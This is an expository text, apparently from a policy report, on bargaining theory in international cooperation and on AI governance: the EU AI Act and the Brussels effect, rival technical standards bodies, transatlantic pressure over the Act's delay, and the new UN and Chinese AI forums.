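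A powerful state can also set the rules, such as who moves first. A first-come, first-served rule gives the first move to whichever country has a satellite ready to launch. Moving first helps only if other countries believe the move cannot be reversed, and a working satellite is fairly good evidence of that.

The remaining method is to change the payoffs. In the battle of the sexes, suppose each power gets 2 from a common standard of its own, 1 from a common standard of the other's, and 0 if their standards differ. A then threatens a trade penalty that lowers B's payoff by 2.5 whenever B insists on its own standard. If A insists on its own standard, B now gets −2.5 by insisting and 1 by giving way. If A gives way, B gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by insisting and 0 by switching to A's standard. B therefore adopts A's standard whatever it expects A to do, and the equilibrium B preferred no longer exists.

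A loses nothing if its threat works. A promise could also get B to adopt A's standard, but A would have to offer B more than 2, which is more than the standard is worth to A. In telecommunications, the United States changed other countries' payoffs partly by changing its own market. Once large companies could buy cheaper services there, a government that kept an expensive monopoly risked losing their business.

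Krasner presented his study as a challenge to theorists who explained regimes mainly by the need to prevent cheating. One of them, Keohane (2010), replied in *Stephen Krasner* that he and Krasner differed in emphasis, not logic, as Krasner had conceded. Institutions can help states reach the Pareto frontier, but states can still fight over where on it they end up. Keohane suggested calling Krasner's position "distributionally sensitive institutionalism".

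### Waiting for the deadline in trade talks

Fearon took some of his evidence from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. Its members negotiated in long rounds, and Fearon argues that they bargained so hard over the terms because they expected the results to bind them.

In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the negotiators ignored the deadlines they set themselves. The deadline that worked came from the US Congress, which had authorized the president to negotiate only until the middle of 1967, and the main concessions came in May of that year. John W. Evans, whose history of the round Fearon quotes, explains that the Americans had reason to hold back their final compromise until they were sure that the others, especially the European Economic Community, would concede nothing more. The others held back because they thought the United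 States could not let the round fail. Evans suggests that they changed their minds when the US administration did not ask Congress for more time.

The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, missed two deadlines set by Congress. The United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give in on farm subsidies, and talks on agriculture collapsed in Brussels in December 1990, just before the US negotiating authority ran out. Congress extended the authority to June 1993, but that date also passed without an agreement. Negotiators reached a deal on 15 December 1993, the last day on which President Clinton could notify Congress of one under a further extension.

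The difference between the two rounds is consistent with a war of attrition, in which a deadline ends the contest only if both sides believe in it. The law behind the 1990 deadline allowed a two-year extension. But many theories of bargaining predict a rush of concessions before a credible deadline. Support for Fearon's particular claim would require evidence that the same governments would have settled sooner if they had expected the agreement to be short-lived. The GATT rounds cannot provide this evidence, because all of them produced commitments that members expected to last.

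A durable institution can either delay agreement or hasten it. It raises the stakes, because its rules will apply for a long time, but it also makes failure more embarrassing. Evans found that the longer a round of trade talks went on, the more political damage a government would suffer if it appeared to have wrecked them. The business press regularly warned that an impasse could bring down the whole trading system. Fearon considers these warnings exaggerated but a real source of pressure. In his model, such pressure makes failure to agree worse for governments and shortens the delay. He adds that repeated talks within one institution create precedents, which can serve as focal points. The institution's procedures also affect who gets the better deal, since they may specify who can propose what, and when.

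The political scientist Joseph Grieco explained trade disputes differently. Drawing on the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, he argued that states may turn down a profitable deal if a partner would gain more and could later use that advantage against them, which scholars call the relative-gains problem. Fearon classes it as a commitment problem, because it would disappear if the partner could promise not to exploit its advantage, and he doubts that it explains much about trade. Grieco and Michael Mastanduno showed that the United States, Japan and the European Community all bargained hard for advantage, and the two scholars treated worries about falling behind in economic growth as support for the relative-gains explanation. Fearon objects that such worries count as support only if a government fears that its partner will use the advantage for military threats or economic extortion, and he considers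 the evidence for that slim. A government may simply want its own high-technology companies to prosper.

Even where the fear is real, states could in principle divide the gains so that the balance between them stayed the same. If they fail because they cannot agree on the division, their dispute is again over terms.

Economic negotiators seem to have worried less about cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, whom Fearon cites, found little evidence that fear of it hampered the 1978 Bonn summit on economic policy. The selection effect limits what this proves, since governments that expect a deal to collapse are unlikely to take it as far as a summit.

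### Holding out in the Cold War

That problem is easier to study in arms control, because historians can follow the same two states through years when they negotiated seriously and years when they did not.

In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to allow inspections on its territory. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that they could not enforce a disarmament agreement without them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev expected inspectors to spy. He told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if there is cheese in a room, you cannot stop a mouse from going for it.

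John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had a reason other than fear of cheating to delay arms control. "The Soviet Bloc economy cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output," he wrote in June 1955. He argued that this gave the United States bargaining power, which it should not give up for little in return. That year he also supported the Open Skies proposal, which would have let each side photograph the other's territory from the air. He wanted to deflect public and allied pressure for arms control, rather than improve monitoring, while the United States continued an arms race in which it was doing well.

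Matthew Evangelista studied these negotiations and concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. If he is right, this was a case of deadlock. Fearon interprets the same evidence as a sign of a war of attrition within the wider Cold War. In his view, Eisenhower and Dulles considered the race costly, but expected the Soviet Union to back down first and thought the eventual terms would be worth the expense.

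Which of these readings is right depends partly on whose preferences decided American policy. Evangelista argues that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not see the race as costly and could block concessions. Fearon answers that they had no formal veto, although their testimony to Congress could sometimes amount to one. He admits that if Eisenhower could not have overruled them, their opposition would have been enough to block an agreement.

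Dulles's memo is still unusually direct evidence that a senior official reasoned as the model describes. It best fits the version in which each state knows only its own cost of waiting, because Dulles was guessing how long the other side could last. His guess was wrong, or at least very early, since the Soviet Union kept up the race for another three decades.

Serious arms control negotiations began with what was easiest to monitor. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent six years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept or how inspectors would carry them out. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory and still allowed underground tests.

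Reconnaissance satellites then made it possible to count missiles from space. The Soviet Union still refused to admit inspectors, but in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I, 1969–1972) it accepted verification by "national technical means", a euphemism for satellites and other remote surveillance. The hardest arguments were now about terms, including how many anti-missile systems each side could have and where, and above all which weapons would count towards the limits. Soviet negotiators wanted to include American aircraft in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union, and the United States refused. The resulting agreement on offensive weapons left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers and did not cover bombers, of which the United States had more.

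This sequence is the best historical support for Fearon's claim that better monitoring can turn a problem of enforcement into a dispute over terms. It also shows why officials' stated reasons are a poor guide to the obstacle they face. Fearon notes that when American military leaders objected that they could not monitor an agreement, the objection was often an acceptable cover for their dislike of its terms. A historian who believed such objections would overestimate how much these leaders feared cheating.

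### A laboratory test of a longer future

In the historical cases, the length of the future never changed on its own, but an experimenter can change it while holding everything else constant. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley paid volunteers to divide a resource worth 1 point, or one dollar, in each period. Player A offered player B a share, which B could accept or reject. If B rejected it, each paid 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. A had a 30 percent chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70 percent chance in every later one, so B's position would worsen after the first period.

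Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each period, setting it at 30 percent for one group of 36 people and 70 percent for another. A higher chance means a longer shadow of the future.

When the chance of continuing is 70 percent, a game lasts 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 periods on average. If B rejects the first offer, it has a 70 percent chance of winning the resource for the whole game, so rejecting is worth 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2, or about 2.13. If B accepts, A will use its stronger position to offer only 0.24 in each later period. Those later shares are worth about 0.56 at the start, so accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if A gives B everything in the first period. B should therefore reject any first offer. When the chance of continuing is only 30 percent, rejecting is worth about 0.80 and the later shares are worth about 0.07, so B should accept a first offer of 0.73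 or more.

Each person played everyone else in their session once, and then everyone repeated the sequence. B rejected the following proportions of first-period offers.

| First-period offers | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first time through | 24% | 43% |
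| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, the groups did not differ the first time, and the difference the second time was suggestive, with a one-sided p-value of 0.08. The effect is much clearer for generous offers, where the theory implies the groups should differ most. The second time, people rejected 61 percent of these offers when the game was likely to continue and 35 percent when it was not, with a p-value below 0.01. Both figures are far from the roughly 100 and 0 percent that the theory implies.

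The overall difference was small partly because players in the 30 percent group offered too little. Their average offer was 0.56 the first time and 0.63 the second, below the 0.73 that B should have demanded. The gap between the groups grew with practice, which Tingley attributes to learning. In a separate test, he had students play the 70 percent version before or after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −5 to 25, so this may have been chance.

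The experiment supports Fearon's 1998 argument only indirectly, because it tests a different mechanism, from his 1995 article on the causes of war. B rejects good offers because A is about to become stronger and cannot promise not to take advantage of it. B would have no such reason if the players' chances in the lottery stayed the same. In the war of attrition, by contrast, neither state expects its bargaining strength to change, and they wait because each wants a different deal. Tingley's players could not wait, since a rejection led straight to the lottery. The results do show that a longer future can make people refuse offers that would leave both players better off, which earlier experiments on repeated games had given little reason to expect.

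### Measuring the future outside the laboratory

Fearon acknowledges that governments' discount rates are hard to measure. Elections, unstable coalitions, domestic pressure to abandon a deal and outside events all affect how much a government values later benefits, and several usually do so at once. He uses how long states expect an agreement to last as a rough substitute.

By this measure, the broad pattern matches his prediction. States expect border settlements to be permanent, and border disputes can last for generations. Japan and Russia have argued over the Kuril Islands since 1945 and have forgone trade and investment as a result. Factions in civil wars, which would have to live under a new constitution indefinitely, also tend to fight for a long time. At the other extreme, governments quickly agree on joint statements about a hostage crisis or a short peacekeeping mission.

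But these disputes differ in many other ways. Territory is hard to divide, and a hostage crisis is urgent. Fearon himself points out that a faction in a civil war may keep fighting because whoever takes power could destroy it regardless of the constitution. This fear of cheating would prolong the war even if nobody disputed the terms.

Statistical studies need a substitute for the discount rate too. Beth Simmons, whom Fearon cites, used government instability in a study of monetary cooperation between the world wars, but warned that it would explain only a small part of the variation. Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009), in *The Shadow of the Future and International Bargaining*, assume that two states have a longer future together if they belong to more of the same international organizations, have faster-growing economies and face no election soon. Tingley welcomes the attempt but doubts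 that these measures isolate the shadow of the future. States that share many organizations, for instance, also know more about each other and have more places to negotiate. Moreover, the study examines whether states start bargaining, whereas Fearon's prediction is about how long they bargain once they start.

Elections are an especially doubtful measure, because a government close to an election does not simply behave as if it were more impatient. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2016), a theoretical study of governments that may lose office during negotiations, shows that this threat can make an agreement more likely or cause talks to fail, depending on how the governments' interests conflict with each other and with those of voters.

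Even with a perfect measure, researchers would need many cases. In Fearon's basic model, halving the discount rate doubles the average delay, but individual disputes vary so much that the difference is easy to miss. If two groups of disputes were identical except that one had half the discount rate of the other, a researcher would need about 33 disputes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Real disputes also differ in their stakes and costs, which would raise the number. A handful of trade rounds and arms treaties can show that states hold out over terms, but that is too few cases to show that they hold out longer because the future matters more to them.

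Oran Young, whose work *Interests, Power, Knowledge* reviews, argues that durable agreements are easier to reach. States often do not know what their position will be in twenty years. If they also know that an institution will be hard to change, they have a reason to choose rules they could accept from any position. Young and Gail Osherenko tested this and related ideas on six cases of environmental and resource problems in the Arctic, with encouraging results. But states had formed a regime in five of the six, so the study provides little evidence about why negotiations fail. Young's argument also applies only while states are unsure who will gain. In the dispute over satellite orbits, the countries that could launch satellites knew which rule favoured them.

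## The European AI Act and the contest over technical standards

Krasner listed moving first as one way a state can get the agreement it prefers, and the European Union has tried this with AI. In 2024 it adopted the AI Act, the world's first comprehensive AI law. The Act covers any company that sells AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the company is based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that legislators kept this reach when they revised the law in 2026. If companies find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere, Europe's rules can become the common ones without a treaty.

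### How one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, a term she coined. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) gives five conditions for it. The market must be so large that foreign companies would rather comply than leave. The regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and must want stricter ones than other regulators do. The rules must apply to something that cannot move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make different versions for different markets.

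Suppose a company earns €400 million a year in the EU, and complying with EU rules costs it €50 million. It will comply. Suppose it would also lose €30 million a year by selling the compliant version elsewhere, because customers there want a feature that the EU restricts. If maintaining a second version costs €80 million a year, the company will sell the EU version everywhere. If it costs €10 million, the company will sell the EU version only in the EU.

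Bradford calls it a de facto effect when companies apply EU rules worldwide. Those companies may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on competitors that do not export. This lobbying can produce a de jure effect, where other countries copy the law.

Two years before the Act passed, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted both effects for parts of it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected makers of medical devices and of some software for managing workers to follow the rules for high-risk systems worldwide, because a company that wants two versions may have to separate them early in development and maintain both. They thought this less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional.

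Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13 percent had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those cited the Act in their disclosures. Of the firms citing the Act, 47 percent have headquarters outside the EU. Multiplying these figures gives about 96 non-EU companies, or 3 percent of the sample. Many of them may be legally required to comply because they sell in Europe, and Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns against confusing this extraterritorial reach with voluntary adoption. A citation in a disclosure also does not show that a company changed the products it sells elsewhere.

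The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes how American firms responded to earlier digital rules by redesigning only their European services. AI developers can do the same with a chatbot feature, but making a separate version of the underlying model for Europe is harder. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in Japan. The Brussels effect is therefore more plausible for safety testing and documentation than for limits on what a product may do.

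Few governments have copied the Act. In 2025 CEPA, a think tank in Washington, named Canada and Brazil as the large economies closest to the European model. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* recounts. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in late 2024, but industry had already weakened some of its provisions. South Korea and Japan passed laws that emphasise innovation and avoid some of the EU's stricter duties.

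Other countries may still borrow parts of the Act. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that the Act's open-ended, procedural rules are better suited to regulators learning from one another than to the rest of the world adopting the EU's text. Critics think even borrowing from it would be a mistake for poorer countries. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that poorer countries that adopted rules like Europe's data protection law lost innovation as a result.

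The process Bradford describes, in which companies that follow European rules press their own governments to adopt them, has also worked poorly in the United States. A company that has paid to meet a foreign rule can instead ask its government to fight it. American technology companies had good reason to do so under President Trump, who was willing to threaten tariffs over European regulation.

### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

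The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which it sorts by risk, and for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned uses, including social scoring and the scraping of online photographs to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or control parts of the power grid, must meet requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight.

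Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

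These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers took effect a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Hajdari lists Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have aligned with parts of it, while Meta refused to sign. This is the EU's clearest success so far in influencing leading American developers, and it depends on their wish to keep selling in Europe.

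### From legal duties to technical tests

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but does not specify how a laboratory should check this. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the procedure. A committee drafts the requirements, and an annex matches each one to a provision of the law. Consultants appointed by the Commission check the match, and the national standards bodies vote. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume they have met the corresponding legal duty. A company may use another method, but must show that it is adequate.

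Such tests are harder to write for AI than for most products, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose testing whether a measured property stays stable. A laboratory would first measure, say, a medical system's error rate with the software version and random settings fixed. It would then vary the conditions as they might vary in use, and report how much the error rate changed. A general standard could define this method for every industry, while hospitals and railways set their own limits on errors.

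The people who write the technical standards largely decide what the AI Act means in practice. The committee responsible, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, draws on more than 1,000 experts in five working groups, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that most of the committee's members come from industry, because civil society groups often lack the money to take part or do not know they can. If the process fails, the European Commission can issue its own "common specifications".

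The standards are very late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. By then the Commission had cited only one harmonised standard, on quality management. It had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, and the code of practice does not provide a presumption of conformity.

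### Delay, and how much American pressure mattered

The EU responded to the missing standards by postponing the duties that depended on them. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Parliament and the member states approved in June 2026, moved the start date for duties on high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. It moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The new law also narrows the definition of a safety component, so that fewer systems count as high-risk, and softens the duty to train staff. It is stricter in one respect, as it bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

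Observers disagree about how much the EU gave up. CEPA called the Commission's original proposal a significant course correction. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the final changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU only gained time. Most of the duties survived in the final law, which supports Raposo's view of their content. For example, the Commission had proposed that companies no longer have to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, but legislators kept the register and simplified the paperwork. However, 16 months is a long delay in AI, and companies will now choose and install many systems before the rules apply.

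American officials had attacked the Act well before the Commission proposed these changes. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Fortune, 2025). Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made the most specific demand on 24 November 2025, days after the Commission published its proposal. According to ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus*, he dismissed the proposal and offered relief from 50 percent tariffs on steel and aluminium only if the EU weakened two other laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.

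That demand cannot explain a proposal that already existed, and it did not concern the AI Act. There was also plenty of pressure within Europe. The Catalan newspaper Ara reports that 46 companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, had asked for simpler rules. The European Union attributed the new dates to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Washington probably made it easier for European politicians to accept a delay, but without standards they would have found it very hard to keep the original dates anyway.

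In the bargaining models described earlier, a side that makes one concession may reveal that it is willing to make others. ECFR argues that softer rules will make the EU more vulnerable to coercion. The American reaction is consistent with that argument, since Lutnick responded to a concession by asking for a larger one.

### The bodies that write AI standards

The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011) describes fields in which one private organisation dominates, so its standard becomes the global rule. In AI, by contrast, several organisations compete. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI or related technology.

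| Body | Who decides | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Writes international AI standards |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European national standards bodies | Writes the standards that support the AI Act, and adapts international ones |
| ITU | Governments, while companies join the technical work | Sets standards for networks and some uses of AI, such as video surveillance |
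| NIST | US government | Publishes voluntary guidance, including its 2023 risk framework |
| CAISI, a centre within NIST | US government | Tests advanced models and promotes American interests in standards |

The EU was first with a law, but ISO and IEC began work on standards before it did, setting up SC 42 in 2017, four years before the Europeans set up JTC 21. An American organisation runs SC 42's secretariat, and the committee first met in Beijing. Its standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, while the EU was still finishing the Act.

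The two committees often work together. The Vienna Agreement lets European and international bodies develop a standard in parallel, which reduces the risk that their standards will diverge. By late 2025 JTC 21 had published 15 standards and was working on 25 more items. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes that some of the published standards were adopted from ISO/IEC.

### What the losing side pays

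For quality management, the European committee JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286, rather than adopt the international one as the test of compliance with the AI Act. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "home-grown" and contrasts it with another of the committee's drafts, which came from ISO and IEC. The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

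ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, and organisations anywhere can use it. EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires companies that supply high-risk systems to have procedures for areas such as design, testing, data and incident reporting. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer route to showing compliance with that article.

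A company outside Europe that has already paid for certification under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore has to do extra work to sell high-risk AI in the EU. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* explains that EN 18286 includes a mapping between the Act's duties and an existing management system, so the company need not start again. But it has to fill the gaps, document them and keep both systems up to date. If the whole world adopted EN 18286, companies that never sell in Europe would have to do this extra work to satisfy a law that does not apply to them. But EU regulators would have had to accept evidence that did not cover everything in Article 17 if the EU had relied on ISO/IEC 42001 alone.

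Standards committees seldom publish their debates, so it is hard to tell how individual delegations argued over AI standards. An older dispute in JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, was much more public. In 2003 China announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to obtain the encryption method from a short list of Chinese companies, some of them competitors. After American protests, China suspended the requirement in 2004 and proposed WAPI as an international standard. In 2006 national delegations rejected it in favor of a rival from the IEEE, an American engineering association.

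China continued to back WAPI after it lost. When China began to approve mobile phones with Wi-Fi in 2009, it required them to support WAPI as well, so manufacturers built both standards into the phones they sold there. This cost them relatively little because a phone can support two security methods. An AI developer could also run two sets of safety tests, but training one model to follow two incompatible sets of rules about its behaviour would be harder.

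### Why early and well-organised countries win

Standards have winners and losers partly because they affect trade. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) counts differing national standards among the most important non-tariff barriers to trade. Their later book, *The New Global Rulers*, attributes 85 percent of international product standards to ISO and IEC. Its surveys of businesses in several countries suggest that a country's influence in these organisations depends on whether its national standards body can supply information in time and present a unified position, rather than on the country's economic power.

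A small working group drafts an ISO standard before all the member countries vote on it. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. By the time of the vote, the group has made most of the technical choices, and a country that dislikes them has to persuade many others to reopen the text. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, a chapter on ISO and IEC, concludes that the procedure favours countries that get involved early, before anyone contests the draft, and that countries with a coordinated, hierarchical system at home are better at doing so.

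European countries fit that description, since each has a national body that gathers its companies' views and passes them upward. The United States has several hundred standards organisations, some of them competing. An American company may hear about an international proposal late, or find that other Americans support a different one. The theory therefore predicts that the US will have less influence than its technology would suggest. In AI, however, American companies and experts were involved in SC 42 from the start, so the US has at least avoided the problem of hearing about proposals late.

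China has coordinated its standards work centrally and submitted many proposals. In 2020 it submitted 830 technical documents on wired communications to the ITU, more than South Korea, the United States and Japan combined. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese official, led the organisation from 2015 to 2022. Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance, which many developing countries might adopt as policy. The number of proposals is a better measure of effort than of influence, since members can reject or rewrite them.

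The United States has responded by competing for posts and by changing the purpose of its own institutions. In 2022 it campaigned for Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, to succeed Zhao, and she beat a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused Chinese companies of trying to shape surveillance standards and told American diplomats to counter such influence. A month earlier the Commerce Department had turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One of CAISI's tasks is to oppose foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome for American companies, which puts it in conflict with Brussels as well as Beijing.

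### When great powers keep rival standards

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued, in Bradford's summary, that standards converge when great powers agree. When they disagree, they produce rival standards and each recruits allies. If one side gains enough of them, the other has to switch.

Suppose a great power values a standard at the share of the foreign market that uses it, from 0 to 1, plus 0.2 if the standard is its own. If a share *s* uses the rival standard, the power's own standard is worth 1 − *s* + 0.2 and the rival's is worth *s*. The power gains by switching only once *s* exceeds the tipping point of 0.6. If the added value of having its own standard is 1 or more instead of 0.2, it never gains by switching, and the two standards can coexist indefinitely.

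Bradford argues, contrary to Drezner, that no rival standard emerges when the conditions for the Brussels effect hold, because companies follow the stricter rule even if the great powers are still arguing. This works when meeting the stricter rule also satisfies the laxer one. A developer that tests a model for six weeks, for example, has also met a two-week requirement. But many rules differ in kind rather than strictness. China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and complying with European rules does not satisfy that requirement. Drezner's prediction fits disputes about content and security better, while Bradford's fits testing and documentation, where rules can often be ranked from lax to strict.

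### Ways to avoid choosing one winner

Mutual recognition lets each side keep its own standard and accept the other's. In the battle of the sexes, this raises each power's payoff when both insist on their own standards. Suppose the payoff rises from 0 to 1.5. Each power then does better by insisting whatever the other does, getting 1.5 rather than 1 if the other insists and 2 rather than 0 if the other gives way, so both keep their own standards. If recognition is worth less than 1, for example because of duplicated paperwork, the original conflict remains.

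Governments can recognise each other's test results or each other's rules. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, approved American laboratories can certify telecommunications equipment for the European market, but they test it against European rules. The part of the agreement on medical devices never came into operation, which suggests that regulators can be reluctant to rely on foreign testers where safety is at stake. Recognising each other's rules goes further, and the main objection is that companies will seek approval wherever it is easiest to get. It also requires two comparable sets of rules, and the United States has no general federal AI law for the EU to recognise.

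*Aiming for AI Interoperability* defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, such as when several countries build the same technical standard into their laws. The layered approach that Bisconti and Galisai recommend for different industries could also work for different countries. Countries would agree on how to measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, for example, and each would set its own limit. A developer could then run one test and send the results to every regulator.

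Somebody still has to choose the common part. A measurement method can favour the developers who designed it or already have the equipment to run it, so the dispute over terms may reappear in a committee that attracts less attention. Overlap is also least useful on the issues that divide governments most. But agreeing on a method carries lower stakes than agreeing on a whole regulatory system, and a country that dislikes the result can still set a stricter limit.

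### What the EU gained by moving first

Moving early gave the EU some bargaining power over companies, but much less over other governments. Leading American developers have adjusted to its rules on general-purpose models, and the Omnibus left the developers' main duties in place. Any country that wants to regulate these models now has a detailed text to work from. But the United States has neither matched the Act nor offered anything in return for changes to it.

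The Act's rules for high-risk systems have so far brought the EU mainly drawbacks. The EU announced deadlines before it had the technical standards that would let companies meet them, and European firms spent money preparing for dates that were later postponed. It also made the Act a less credible commitment by amending it less than eight months after the Commission proposed the changes. Legislators could restore some credibility by keeping to the December 2027 deadline. JTC 21 would have to finish the remaining standards well before then, and the Commission would have to cite them early enough for companies to use them.

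## The United Nations dialogue and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The EU tried to shape common AI rules by legislating first, but states can also try to choose the forum where everyone will negotiate. In July 2026, two new forums opened within ten days of each other. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva for all 193 member states, and 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign the founding treaty of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

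### How a forum shapes its results

Suppose seven states want an international agreement on AI. Its focus can fall anywhere on a scale from 0 (only safety) to 1 (only development, meaning help for poorer countries to build and use AI). Three states favor 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the other four favor 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each prefers outcomes closer to its own position, and the present arrangement is at 0.4. The result depends on the forum in which they negotiate.

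| Forum | Result |
|---|---|
| The three safety-minded states alone, by majority vote | 0.2 |
| All seven, by majority vote, with proposals from anyone | 0.6 |
| All seven, by majority vote, with the state at 0.9 choosing the only proposal | Just under 0.8 |
| All seven, by consensus | Stays at 0.4 |

The seven states want the same things in all four cases. When anyone can make proposals and a majority decides, the state in the middle gets its way, because a majority opposes any move away from its position. Excluding four members changes which state is in the middle. Control of the agenda matters because the state at 0.6 prefers any proposal between 0.4 and 0.8 to the present 0.4. Under consensus, the outcome stays at 0.4 because any move would make at least three states worse off.

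Real institutions differ in the same ways. The ITU gives each country one vote, which helped developing countries in the dispute over satellite orbits. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2016, weights votes largely by capital. China holds over a quarter of the votes, so it can block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority.

A host country also has some control over who attends. In 2025 the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials who wanted to attend the UN General Assembly in New York. Hosting a permanent headquarters brings more lasting advantages, since the host's officials live nearby and its citizens can apply for jobs more easily.

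States that would prefer one forum to two, but disagree about which, are again in a battle of the sexes. Unlike with standards, however, a state can join several forums. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American coalition on AI supply chains, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO treaty three weeks later. Taking part in both mainly requires fees and officials' time. Kazakhstan would face a harder choice if the two groups adopted incompatible rules, or if either required its members to leave the other.

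### The UN Dialogue and its scientific panel

UN members promised a dialogue and a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that they adopted in 2024. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 without a vote. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a place for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share best practices. The Dialogue has no power to make binding rules.

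The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and publish an annual report. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. In February 2026, 117 countries, including China and many European states, voted in the Assembly to appoint the members. Only the United States, which rejects UN governance of AI, and Paraguay voted against.

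No country can have more than two citizens on the panel, so Americans and Chinese together hold at most a tenth of the seats. According to the panel's report, the two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, with roughly 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. That gap makes the vote of 117 to 2 less impressive than it looks, because a majority in the Assembly can create a forum but cannot make the countries that build the most advanced AI follow its advice.

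*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first session of the United Nations dialogue, on 6 and 7 July. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups discussed four themes: the opportunities of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The EU's representative called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

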